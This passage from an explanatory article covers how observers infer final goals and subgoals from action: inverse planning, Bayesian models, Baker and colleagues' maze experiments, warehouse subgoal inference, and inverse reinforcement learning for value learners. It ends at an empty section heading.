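# Inferring Final Goals and Subgoals from Observed Action

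## Final goals, subgoals and inverse planning

Goal inference means judging what someone wants from what they do. It usually includes judging which parts of the action the person wanted for their own sake and which were only steps towards something else. Psychologists study how adults and infants make this distinction. Computer scientists have a practical interest in it because a program that learns what people want by watching them has to make it too. Much of the formal work is based on inverse planning, in which the observer works out which goals would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the person did.

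Take a woman who walks home from work and stops at a bakery every evening. The bakery lies a few streets off her direct route, so the stop costs her some time. An observer who follows her for a month will know the route by heart and may still not know why she makes the stop. At least five readings fit:

- She buys bread for her mother, who cannot get out. The stop is a means.
- She enjoys it: the warmth, the smell, ten minutes' talk with the baker. The stop is an end in itself.
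- She has a habit. There was once a reason to go, the reason has gone, and the street corner still sets her turning left.
- She keeps a custom. In her family one brings home a loaf after work, and she does it because that is how it is done.
- Bread comes in handy whatever the evening turns out to hold (supper, guests, tomorrow's sandwiches), so she buys it before she has decided on anything.

On an ordinary evening, all five produce the same walk. An observer can distinguish them only when something changes, or when the observer knows more about her than her route.

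### Ends, means, subgoals and waypoints

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. A means is an act or state that the agent pursues because it helps bring about something else. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, usually call final goals "terminal" and means "instrumental". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines terminal goals as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end.

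Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, offers an intuitive test for telling final goals from subgoals. An action is instrumental if one would not expect to see it when the goal does not require it. Pulling a cork gives access to wine, so nobody expects it when the bottle is empty or when all the glasses already have wine in them. In the bakery example, the test is whether she still stops on days when her mother has bread. If she walks straight home, the stop was a means to her mother's bread. If she still stops, she may enjoy it, but she may also be following a habit or custom, or have some other use for the loaf. The test can therefore rule out one end that the stop might have served, but it does not by itself show that the stop is an end.

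Means also form chains. The loaf is a means to her mother's supper, and the supper is a means to her mother's health or comfort. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a rough account of where such chains end. People attribute to one another a familiar list of basic desires, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. According to Dennett, naming one of these typically ends the "Why?" game of asking for reasons, because nobody needs an ulterior motive for wanting comfort. People also attribute to an agent a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends. A desire that fits neither rule needs a special explanation.

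A waypoint is a state that observed paths pass through, whatever the reason. If the only street between office and home runs past the post office, the post office is only a waypoint. A subgoal is an intermediate state that a plan aims at before its final goal. The bakery is a good candidate for a subgoal because it lies off the direct route. A subgoal need not be a means to what comes after it. Stopping for bread, for example, doesn't help the woman get home. When researchers say that a walker has a subgoal on the way to a final goal, they often mean only that she intends to go to one place and then to another. She may or may not want something at the first place for its own sake.

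### Planning as a decision problem

To infer goals from actions, an observer needs some idea of how goals produce actions. The standard formal tool is the Markov decision problem, which describes choices over time when what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses it to represent what an observer assumes about an agent and its surroundings.

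The states describe everything relevant about the situation, such as where the woman is, whether the bakery is open, and whether she is carrying a loaf. The actions are what she can do from each state, such as walking a block north or going through a door. The transitions give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Crossing a street almost always has the intended result. A difficult golf shot, one of Baker and colleagues' examples, can end up in many places, so its transition probabilities are spread over many states. The reward is how good a state or step is in itself. Drawbacks such as effort and lost time count as negative reward. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

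A state's value differs from its reward because it also includes the reward an agent can expect from everything the state leads to. Suppose the woman stops at the bakery only for her mother's sake. Being there then has slightly negative reward, since she has walked out of her way and has to queue, but it has high value, because half an hour later her mother will have bread. If she goes for pleasure, the reward of being there is itself positive. Planners choose by value, so in both cases she turns off the direct route at the same corner. Marklund and colleagues point out that people generally choose this way. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, may be thinking about how each will age. From the choice, an observer can tell which option the person expected to bring more total reward, but not when they expected that reward to come.

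The link from value to action goes through the value of taking a particular step. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, write it as follows, for an agent with goal g:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′) − C(a)

Here V_g(s′) is the value of the next state given the goal, C(a) is the cost of the action, and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people hesitate, misremember the way and wander, so the models use a softer rule, known as softmax:

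P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The parameter β, which Baker and colleagues call the level of determinism, sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. Suppose one of two actions is better by one unit. With β at 0, the agent picks either with equal probability. With β at 1, it picks the better one about 73% of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99% of the time.

An observer who assumes a high β must find a purpose in every detour, while one who assumes a low β can explain the bakery detour as wandering. The observer's conclusions about goals therefore depend on the planner model, the assumption about how an agent turns goals and beliefs into actions.

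### Running the model backwards

The planning model runs from goals to actions, and the observer wants to go the other way. Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the reversal possible:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given the observed actions. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. It comes from the softmax rule, and when each action has only one possible result, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive steps. The second factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observation. The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each goal, then divides each result by the sum over all the goals under consideration to get probabilities.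 These goals make up the hypothesis space, and the observer cannot infer a goal outside it.

To compare two goals, the observer needs to know only how much more plausible one was to begin with and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the actions are under that goal than under the other. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a long detour can produce a large ratio even when each step is only mildly surprising.

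Inferring a goal from an action is difficult because many goals can lead to the same action. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe a friend in a kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. She might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, or she might be pouring as a step towards drinking. The movement alone doesn't show which of these is her goal. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, in which the data don't determine the cause and only further assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Vision has the same difficulty, since infinitely many arrangements of objects could cast the same image on the eye. Baker and colleagues add that a sufficiently complicated goal can fit any behaviour as closely as one likes. For example, a subgoal at every bend in a path would explain the whole path. The prior limits this by making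 goals with more parts less probable, so an extra subgoal is favoured only if it makes the actions much more likely.

As a working rule, a step that efficiently serves a known goal needs no further explanation, but if a step takes effort and serves no known goal, the observer infers a separate goal for it. If the observer already knows about the mother, the detour to the bakery is about the most efficient way to get her bread, so every step of it is probable. If "get home" is the only goal the observer has in mind, each step off the direct route is improbable, and the hypothesis that visiting the bakery was also a goal quickly becomes more probable.

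This inference depends on the observer knowing about the mother. An observer who doesn't know about her sees the same extra effort and infers that the woman likes bakeries. Habit raises a different difficulty because it is not a goal. If the observer's hypothesis space contains only goals, the observer will attribute one to the woman even when she is acting out of habit.

The formulas above assume that the woman knows the relevant facts about her surroundings, but she might walk to the bakery without knowing that it is shut. To handle such cases, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision problem, in which the agent receives only observations of the state and holds a belief, a probability distribution over what the state might be. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) sets the problem up this way, with the goal determining the reward,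 and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a version of Bayes' rule that recovers goals and beliefs together. This model is more realistic, but it allows more explanations for the same action, since a walk to a closed bakery can now reflect either a false belief about opening hours or a wish to go there regardless.

### Where the idea comes from

The formal models are fairly recent, but the idea behind them is older. Dennett called it the intentional stance. To predict what something will do, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Inverse planning uses the same rationality assumption to infer goals from behaviour.

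Researchers in artificial intelligence came to a similar problem through stories and conversation. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented a system called BELIEVER as a psychological theory in which observers understand actions by inferring the actor's goal and organising the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) called plan recognition the inverse of plan synthesis and complained that nearly all work on it had been limited to particular domains, such as story understanding or computer interfaces. Much of the classic work used logic to determine whether the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient for some goal. Probabilistic versions allowed degrees of confidence, but Baker and colleagues object that they required knowing in advance how people with each goal behave, or estimating it from many examples. A general principle of rational action lets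 an observer make predictions in entirely new settings.

That principle came from research on infants. György Gergely and Csibra proposed that babies take a teleological stance, which resembles Dennett's but doesn't involve beliefs or desires. It relates the action, the end state and the physical constraints on the actor, all of which are outside the actor's mind. According to *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), a goal state explains an action if and only if the action appears to be the most justifiable one available towards that goal within the constraints.

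An observer could also narrow down the possible goals without assuming efficiency, either by recalling what an action has usually led to or by imagining being in the actor's place. Csibra and Gergely grant that both methods work well for familiar actions by familiar kinds of actor. Recall alone is unreliable when an action has several regular effects. Running makes people sweat, for example, but someone sprinting towards a bus stop is presumably trying to catch the bus. Imagining oneself in the actor's place fails when the actor is too unlike the observer. Assuming efficiency works for new actions and unfamiliar kinds of actor, but it leads to mistakes when the observer misjudges what constrains the actor.

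The last contribution came from machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns to act in ways that earn high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the reverse task of inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, which brings the method very close to the formula above. The psychological models differ from these methods mainly in the goals they consider. People attribute goals that concern particular objects and places, sometimes with preferred routes, and these are much more structured than an arbitrary assignment of rewards to states. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind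 with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines the Bayesian method with language models.

### Why a value learner needs the distinction

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their actions, choices or words in order to act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) describes one version as a game between a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. A value learner will act in situations the human has not yet faced, where a mistake about which goals are means and which are ends can show up even if all its earlier predictions were right.

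In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to infer why. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. An assistant that only had to predict her next order from the same menu could ignore the difference.

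Means can be replaced when circumstances change, but ends cannot. If the bakery closes and the woman was going for her mother's sake, a helper can have bread delivered, and she loses nothing and probably saves twenty minutes. If she went because she liked being there, delivery won't replace what she cared about. A helper can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating the visits as an end when they were a means, and may then keep arranging them long after her mother has moved away and they have stopped doing anyone any good.

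How easily an end can be replaced depends on how specifically one describes it. The bakery has no substitute if the goal is "visiting this bakery", but it is one of several possible means if the goal is "a friendly word on the way home". So a learner has to find the right description of what the person wants as well as the right place in the chain of means and ends. The same thing can also be both a means and an end. Alice may like vegetables a little but eat them mostly for her health, in which case the assistant needs to know how much each motive contributes to her choice.

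## How adults infer a stop on the way to a goal

Adults make judgements like the one about the bakery all the time, and Baker and colleagues designed their 2009 experiments to test whether inverse planning predicts them. They start with the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns round and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying on to the next thing. The researchers built a model of an observer for each explanation, added a rival model based on a simple rule of thumb, and compared all four with people's judgements about figures moving through mazes.

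### Four models of the observer

In every model, the figure stands on a square of a grid and can stay there or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. The penalty is 1 for standing still or stepping north, south, east or west, and √2 for a diagonal step. Penalties stop when the figure reaches its goal, so an efficient figure takes the shortest route round any walls. The softmax rule lets the figure stray from that route, and it strays less often when β is higher. The models differ only in the goals that the observer considers.

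- **M1, a fixed goal.** The figure has one goal and keeps it until it gets there. The observer can explain a detour only as noise, by assuming a low β.
- **M2, a changing goal.** After each step the figure may switch to another goal, with a probability set by γ (gamma). With γ at 0 this is the same as M1. As γ rises, earlier steps matter less, because they may have served a goal that the figure has since dropped.
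- **M3, a final goal with a possible subgoal.** The figure has one final goal but may intend to pass through another place first. The prior probability that it has such a subgoal is κ (kappa). With κ at 0 this is again M1.
- **H, the latest step.** The goal is probably whatever the figure has just moved towards. This is M2 with γ at its maximum of 1, so that the rest of the path carries no information.

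*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) reported an earlier version of the first two experiments, with the labels M2 and M3 swapped.

A change of goal and a subgoal can explain the same bend in a path, but they lead to different predictions. There is reason to expect the woman in the street to turn round at the same spot tomorrow if she was posting a letter and posts one every day, but not if she changed her mind.

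### Judging a goal while the figure is moving

Sixteen people from MIT's volunteer pool took part in the first experiment. The researchers told them that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, and that the aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not through walls. The maze was 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goal A was always in the top right corner, goal B was always in the bottom right, and goal C appeared in one of four places. A wall, either solid or with a gap, extended up from the bottom edge. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway along the path, and participants picked the most likely goal and then rated the others relative to it.

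The clearest evidence of how people reasoned comes from comparing clips with and without a gap in the wall. The alien makes the same movements in both, walking over the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, this is essentially the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally likely. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B would have taken the shorter route through it, so people rated B much lower.

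In some of the clips with a gap, the alien turned down towards B after all a few steps later. People quickly changed their answer to B. The changing-goal model did too, because it allows for the alien having headed for A or C earlier and then switched. The fixed-goal model still favoured A because it weighed the whole path equally, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B. The latest-step rule matched people's change to B but not their answers just before the turn. The alien's last movement at that point fitted A and B equally well, so the rule rated them nearly the same. People still thought A was almost twice as likely, because the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap.

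Across all the clips, people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of the changing-goal model, 0.96 with those of the latest-step rule, 0.93 with those of the subgoal model and 0.82 with those of the fixed-goal model. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and predictions rose and fell in perfect proportion. Baker and colleagues calculated these figures by cross-validation, which guards against favouring a model just because it has more parameters to adjust. The difference between 0.97 and 0.96 was statistically significant but small. On most clips the alien was following a shortest path to one goal, and all four models made similar predictions. Nearly all the large errors came from the few clips where the alien's latest steps were ambiguous or contradicted its earlier path.

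The fixed-goal model also needed a much lower β than the others to fit people's ratings, 0.5 compared with 2 or more. An observer who can't consider a change of goal or a stop on the way has to treat every detour as a planning error, and so infers that the alien plans poorly. An observer who can consider more possible goals can assume a more competent planner.

### Judging a goal in retrospect

In the second experiment, another sixteen people saw the alien's whole path before they answered. A red cross then marked an earlier point on the path, and they rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. The 95 clips were built from the same mazes and paths.

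The models' predictions now differed. The fixed-goal and subgoal models assume one goal, simple or complex, for the entire path, so they predict the same answer at every marked point, but people's answers changed from point to point. The changing-goal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers and the latest-step rule's had 0.91, compared with 0.58 for the subgoal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. In the 2007 analysis, Baker and colleagues got a better fit for the subgoal model, 0.78, but the changing-goal model still fit far better.

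This is good evidence that people can think of an agent's goals as changing over time. It is weaker evidence against subgoals, because the question asked what the alien had in mind at a given moment. Someone with a letter to post has the postbox in mind before posting it and home in mind afterwards, even if she planned the whole trip before leaving. A model that gives only one answer for the whole trip will do badly on this question whether or not people are thinking about subgoals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to infer changes of goal. They also suspect that people expected more erratic movement because the instructions said the scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

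### Predicting a new path

One way to test whether people infer an intended stop is to ask them what the agent will do next time. Baker and colleagues did this in 2005 with sixteen observers and an animated mouse. The mouse ran to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall, and the researchers told the observers that it had learned a more or less direct route from any starting place. Each observer saw two series of four runs. In one series the mouse always ran directly to the cheese, and in the other it first went to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After each run, the observers rated whether, from a new starting place, the mouse would go directly to the cheese or by way of the spot.

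After the direct runs, observers always leaned towards the direct route. In the other series, they leaned the same way after the first run, which was identical, but grew more confident with each further run that the mouse would go through the spot. The spot was a waypoint in both series, since all four runs in each passed through it, but observers treated it as a subgoal only when the mouse went out of its way to reach it.

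The third experiment in the 2009 paper varied the evidence for a subgoal more systematically. Twenty-three people watched aliens move through a maze with one visible goal, a small orange triangle. The eight versions differed in whether the paths were direct or indirect, whether the maze had a wall, and whether the possible stop was near the triangle or far from it. In each version, participants saw the same alien take four paths from different starting places. After each path, they rated two possible routes from a new starting place, one direct and one through the possible stop. Participants who had inferred a subgoal should have expected the route through the possible stop.

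- **Direct paths with a wall.** The alien goes round the wall to the triangle. Its path bends every time, and all the paths pass through one common point. But the wall fully explains the bend, since there is no shorter way. People did not infer a subgoal.
- **Direct paths without a wall.** The alien takes the shortest way from each starting place, and the paths have no midpoint in common. People gave even less credence to a subgoal here than they did with the wall. A wall makes a stop at the bend unnecessary but still possible, whereas no single stop fits a set of paths that never cross the same point.
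- **Indirect paths without a wall.** The path bends although nothing is in the way. If the alien only wanted to reach the triangle, the extra steps would have to be mistakes. People inferred a subgoal, and became surer of it with each path.
- **Indirect paths with a wall.** On the second, third and fourth paths, the alien starts from the opposite side of the wall and still travels to the same point before going to the triangle. This took it further out of its way than the indirect paths in the open maze, and people drew the strongest conclusion.

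Stops far from the triangle also gave stronger evidence than nearby ones, because they required longer detours. In a simulation for the 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues had isolated the wall's effect by giving their model the same three bent paths with and without a wall. With the wall, the model predicted a straight path for the next run, and without it, a bent one.

A longer detour is stronger evidence of an intended stop because an observer who considers only the final goal must attribute every extra step to chance. Repeated detours to the same place are also evidence, since chance detours should lead to different places. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person going home from work. An occasional small deviation could mean anything, but a detour of a few blocks at the same place and time each day looks intentional. The evidence is strongest when the person starts from somewhere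 else, such as a doctor's office or an off-site meeting, and they still pass through the same place however far away it is.

The social psychologist Fritz Heider described this cue in 1958 and called it equifinality. An outcome that stays the same while the circumstances vary suggests intention. New starting places also help rule out explanations the observer hasn't thought of. In the bakery example, the woman might go past the shop every evening because the direct street from her office is badly lit. If she also goes there on her way home from a dentist on the other side of town, the badly lit street no longer explains her route. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about how much a learner can gain from such varied environments.

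The subgoal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings in this experiment, and the model did well over a wide range of values for β and κ. The fixed-goal model's correlation was −0.03, because it always predicted the direct route. The other two models had no natural way to carry a goal over from one path to the next, so Baker and colleagues extended them to make predictions. Both then had a correlation of 0.54. They treated each bend as an arbitrary change of goal, so they predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

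| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest step | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M3 was the only one of the four models that could represent a stop planned in advance, which makes the large gap in the last column less surprising. The experiment is good evidence that people represent such stops, but weaker evidence that they do so exactly as M3 does. M3 also closely matched how the ratings changed from one path to the next, which is a better test of the second claim.

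### Why the model does not find a subgoal in every wobble

M3's prior penalizes complex goals, so the model doesn't add a subgoal at every bend in the path. Statisticians call this trade-off between simplicity and fit the Bayesian Occam's razor.

Part of the penalty comes from κ, which limits the total probability given to subgoals. The rest comes from the number of possible stops. The maze in the third experiment had 136 squares, and M3 allowed a subgoal on any of them, so each possible stop gets only a small share of κ.

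The bakery example shows the size of these effects. Suppose the detour costs the woman three extra steps and β is 1. Before seeing her walk, the observer gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the bakery is part of her goal and 0.9 to the hypothesis that she only wants to get home. As a simplification, apply the softmax rule to whole routes instead of single steps. If the bakery is part of her goal, her route wastes no steps. If she only wants to get home, it wastes three, which makes it less probable by a factor of e³, or about 20. After n such evenings, the odds that the bakery is part of her goal are:

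odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × e^(3n)

After one detour, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 (a probability of 0.69). After two, they are about 45 to 1 (0.98).

The result depends heavily on β. If the observer thinks the woman plans more carefully and sets β at 2, a single detour brings the probability to 0.98. With β at 0.5, one detour brings it only to 0.33, because someone who wanders that much might well end up outside a bakery by accident.

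The number of evenings the observer needs also depends on why she considered the bakery. This calculation assigned the whole 0.1 to that one shop. Suppose instead that the observer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the woman has some regular stop, and that it is equally likely to be at any of fifty places. The probability that she stops at the bakery then starts at 0.002. If the bakery is the only one of the fifty on her route, one detour raises that probability to about 0.04, two to 0.47 and three to 0.95. The observer reaches the same conclusion, but after more evenings.

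Even a one-step deviation can reveal a subgoal if it happens often enough in the same place. With β at 1, a single deviation of this size multiplies the odds in favor of a stop by only e, or about 2.7, while the prior odds against any particular stop are 450 to 1. If she strays by one step at the same corner every evening, one subgoal explains every deviation, so the penalty for adding a subgoal applies only once, and the evidence outweighs it by the seventh evening. Deviations at a different corner each evening would each need a new subgoal with its own penalty, so the observer does better to treat them all as noise.

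These calculations assume that the woman has the same goal every evening, as M3 assumes that an alien has the same goal on all its paths. A single evening on which she walks straight home would then be very strong evidence against the hypothesis that her goal includes the bakery. But real people stop for bread when they have run out, so the observer needs to consider goals that depend on circumstances, such as "stop at the bakery if there is no bread at home".

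### Which kind of goal do people consider?

The model with changing goals best fitted people's inferences in the first two experiments, and the model with subgoals did so in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people used Bayesian reasoning twice, first to work out which kind of goal best explained everything they had seen in the experiment, and then to choose a particular goal of that kind.

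To check this, the researchers calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements. This fits their suggestion, but the two rankings of the models agree only on first place. In the first experiment, the latest-step rule gave the aliens' paths the lowest probability but matched people's judgements second best. The researchers also made the suggestion after seeing the results, to explain a puzzle in the data, so it still needs its own experiment.

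There are other reasons the findings may not generalize. The models were fitted to the average ratings of a few dozen volunteers from one university, and an average can rise smoothly even if each person decides suddenly at a different point. The mazes were tiny, and participants knew from the instructions that they were watching intelligent beings pursue goals. Outside the laboratory, an observer may first have to decide whether a movement had a goal at all. Baker and colleagues also point out that people may be unusually good at planning movement through space and at judging other people's plans for it.

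The models also assume that the alien knows the whole maze. If it takes a long route because it doesn't know about a shortcut, M3 could wrongly infer that it meant to stop along the way. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their model infers what an agent believes, wants and can see together from how it moves.

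### The inferred subgoal is something wanted in addition

M3 infers a subgoal only when the final goal doesn't explain part of the agent's path. When a wall is in the way, going around the end of it is a means of reaching the triangle, so M3 infers no subgoal there. If the alien goes through the same point after the wall is gone, M3 does infer a subgoal, because the detour no longer helps the alien reach the triangle. M3's subgoals are therefore things the alien seems to want in addition to the triangle, rather than steps toward reaching it.

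In their 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues describe a complex goal as a desired end state combined with a "desired means" of achieving it. This wording can be misleading, because the "desired means" in their model is just a requirement to pass through a certain place along the way, and the mouse could reach the cheese more quickly without it.

M3 also can't distinguish between an agent who wants the stop for its own sake and one who wants it as a means to something the observer can't see. The probability of 0.98 calculated above is for the hypothesis that the bakery is part of the woman's goal, which covers several of the original readings. Suppose the observer initially thinks that, if she goes to the bakery on purpose, she is three times as likely to be going for her mother's bread as for the pleasure of being there. Both motives predict the same detour, so the likelihood ratio between them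 is 1 and the detour doesn't change their relative odds. After two evenings, the observer assigns a probability of about 0.73 to the mother's bread and 0.24 to pleasure. After a hundred evenings, the observer will be certain that she means to visit the bakery, but the odds between the two motives will still be three to one.

The experiments are evidence that adults infer intended stops, but they leave open the same question of whether adults think of those stops as means or as ends. Participants rated where the alien would go next, and nobody asked them why it went there. One participant may have imagined that the alien was collecting something at the stop, and another that it liked the spot, and both would have given the same rating.

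Part of the difficulty is that nothing happens at a stop in these mazes. The model represents only the positions of the alien, the walls and the goals, so the alien can't pick up anything it will need later. On most real errands, a stop does change something. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a cook to fetch two eggs, which brings the kitchen closer to making both a frittata and a soufflé. If the model includes whether the eggs have arrived, fetching them is part of the shortest way to a frittata, and no separate subgoal is needed to explain the trip. The same is true of the bakery if the observer's model includes the loaf and the mother's supper as well as the streets.

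## How observers divide a long task into steps

M3 allows one stop on the way to one final goal. Most everyday tasks have more steps, and people don't do them the same way each time. An observer must therefore work out how many versions of the task there are and which steps belong to each. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) presents a model of an observer who does both, and compares the model with people watching deliveries in an imaginary warehouse.

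The warehouse has three delivery points and nine items in three rows. Every job has one delivery point and one or more item lists. Each list names one to three items, with at most one from each row. For each delivery, a scheduler picks one of the job's lists. Workers may collect items not on the list if this adds no steps to their route, so seeing a worker pass item 5 is only weak evidence that item 5 was on the list.

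### From paths to lists

In the model, a subgoal sequence is an ordered series of places that ends at the destination, here a list of items followed by a delivery point. To calculate the probability of a path given a list, Nakahashi and colleagues split the path wherever the worker reaches the next item. They apply the softmax rule within each piece, with that item as the goal, and multiply the probabilities of all the steps. A path that misses an item on the list gets a probability of zero. A step that would be wasteful on the way to the delivery point can be efficient on the way to the second item, so an efficient path often changes direction at a subgoal.

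The number of lists is unknown, so the model needs a prior that doesn't fix it. Nakahashi and colleagues use the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant where new customers tend to join the fuller tables. Each observed path is a customer and each table has one list. For any one of N paths, the prior probabilities are:

P(same list as n_k of the other paths) = n_k / (N − 1 + α)

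P(a new list) = α / (N − 1 + α)

The researchers set α at 0.015. If seven paths already share a list, the odds that the eighth shares it too are about 467 to 1 before anyone looks at where it goes. The number of lists has no upper limit. All lists start out equally probable, so the preference for reusing a few of them comes entirely from the restaurant process.

In a larger warehouse, the paths can be grouped in too many ways to check them all, so the model samples groupings. It starts with a separate list for each path. It then takes the paths one at a time and reassigns each to an existing list or a new one, with probability proportional to the prior multiplied by the fit. Next, it draws a new list for each group from the lists that fit every path in that group. It repeats these two steps for 5,000 rounds and estimates each list's probability as the share of rounds in which that list appears.

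### What people inferred in the warehouse

Twenty-nine adults, recruited online, judged 22 jobs. For each job they saw eight paths and said how many lists there were and which items were on them. The proportion of people who chose a given list had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's predictions. Three rivals did much worse:

| Model of the observer | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full model: groups paths that share a list | 0.973 |
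| Independent: same planning rule, but interprets each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy: puts every item on the path on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility: counts how many paths contain the list | 0.267 |

Most possible lists fit few of the paths in any job, so a model can easily get credit for ruling them out. But the rival models could do the same, and the only difference between the independent model and the full model is that the independent model doesn't group the paths.

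In one job, every path went out of its way to reach item 5 and also passed some other item. People and the full model inferred that the list was just item 5. A single path can't show this, because a list with item 5 and the other item fits it just as well. Seeing that item 5 is the constant part requires comparing all eight paths. The rival models inferred more lists than the paths required.

Another job had two lists, one with only item 1 and one with only item 3. Every path was already an efficient route to the delivery point, so there were no detours to reveal the lists, but people still identified both. They seem to have judged that the workers passed those items too often for coincidence.

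This result qualifies the rule that an efficient step needs no further explanation. Suppose the woman in the bakery example has three equally short routes home, and only one passes the bakery. If she only wants to get home, she takes that route a third of the time. If she also means to pass the bakery, she always takes it. Each evening she takes that route triples the odds that she means to pass the bakery. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they are even after two such evenings and 729 to 1 after eight, although she has never taken an unnecessary step. But she may just prefer a street with trees, and the model would still infer a subgoal on it.

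The participants had considerable help, because they knew that there were item lists, how long a list could be and what the items were for. The model does not account for efficiency when it predicts which list comes next, although Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that people who can choose between versions of a task usually prefer the easier one.

In a second study, a simulation without human participants, a program watched earlier deliveries and then tried to help a worker by fetching one of the items. With the full model, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the lists from the start, even after watching only a few paths. The score was 100 points for a completed delivery minus 2 for each step the worker took. This scoring was based on the assumption that the worker would be glad to skip the trip to the shelf, which cannot be learned from the lists.

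### Dividing demonstrations into segments

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a person demonstrates a task with several stages. Classical inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to the whole demonstration. This fails even for a simple loop through several targets and back to the start, because a planner with a fixed reward for each place would head for the most rewarding place and stay near it.

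Michini and How (2012) introduced Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a subgoal, usually a single rewarded location, to every recorded action in a demonstration. The Chinese restaurant process again keeps the number of subgoals down, but here it groups single actions instead of whole paths. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and extends it.

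The original method ignores when and where the actions took place, so it can easily mistake a wobble for a change of plan. It also can't predict what the demonstrator would do somewhere new, because it gives each subgoal the same probability everywhere. When a person walks straight up a grid, the most likely subgoals should be straight ahead, but the method's softmax rule also gives high probability to the far corners. It does this because the values it compares depend partly on how easy it is to stay at a place after reaching it, which isn't evidence of where the person was going.

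Šošić and colleagues changed the scoring rule to compare the relative advantages of the available actions. They also changed the prior so that nearby places, or actions close together in time, tend to share a subgoal. They then recorded eight sets of movements by guiding a robot arm by hand, and marked where they thought each subgoal began and ended. Measured against these markings, the extended method's errors in locating the subgoals were on average more than 70% smaller than the original's. The researchers call their markings somewhat subjective near the transitions between subgoals.

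The segments help predict behaviour, but accurate predictions don't show that the demonstrator had those subgoals. In another test, Šošić and colleagues generated behaviour from random reward functions, some of which gave rewards in so many places that dividing the task into subgoals made little sense. Their method still predicted the behaviour better than its competitors, so it can find useful segments even when the agent didn't plan in segments.

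The number of segments may also depend on the researcher. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) argue that methods based on this kind of prior often produce redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. Their own method divides an animal's path into periods with different reward functions, and the researcher sets the number of reward functions in advance. On records of mice exploring a labyrinth, it predicted behaviour better than a method in which rewards change gradually. Zhu and colleagues regard choosing the number as an advantage, because it lets researchers decide how finely to distinguish between intentions. But it also makes the number of intentions partly a choice about how to describe the mouse's behaviour.

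None of these methods can represent why the agent performed a segment. If someone guides a robot arm to a sponge and then to a dirty plate, the methods output two segments, each with its own target. A robot that has learned these segments may still go to the sponge when the plate is already clean.

### Desires with parts

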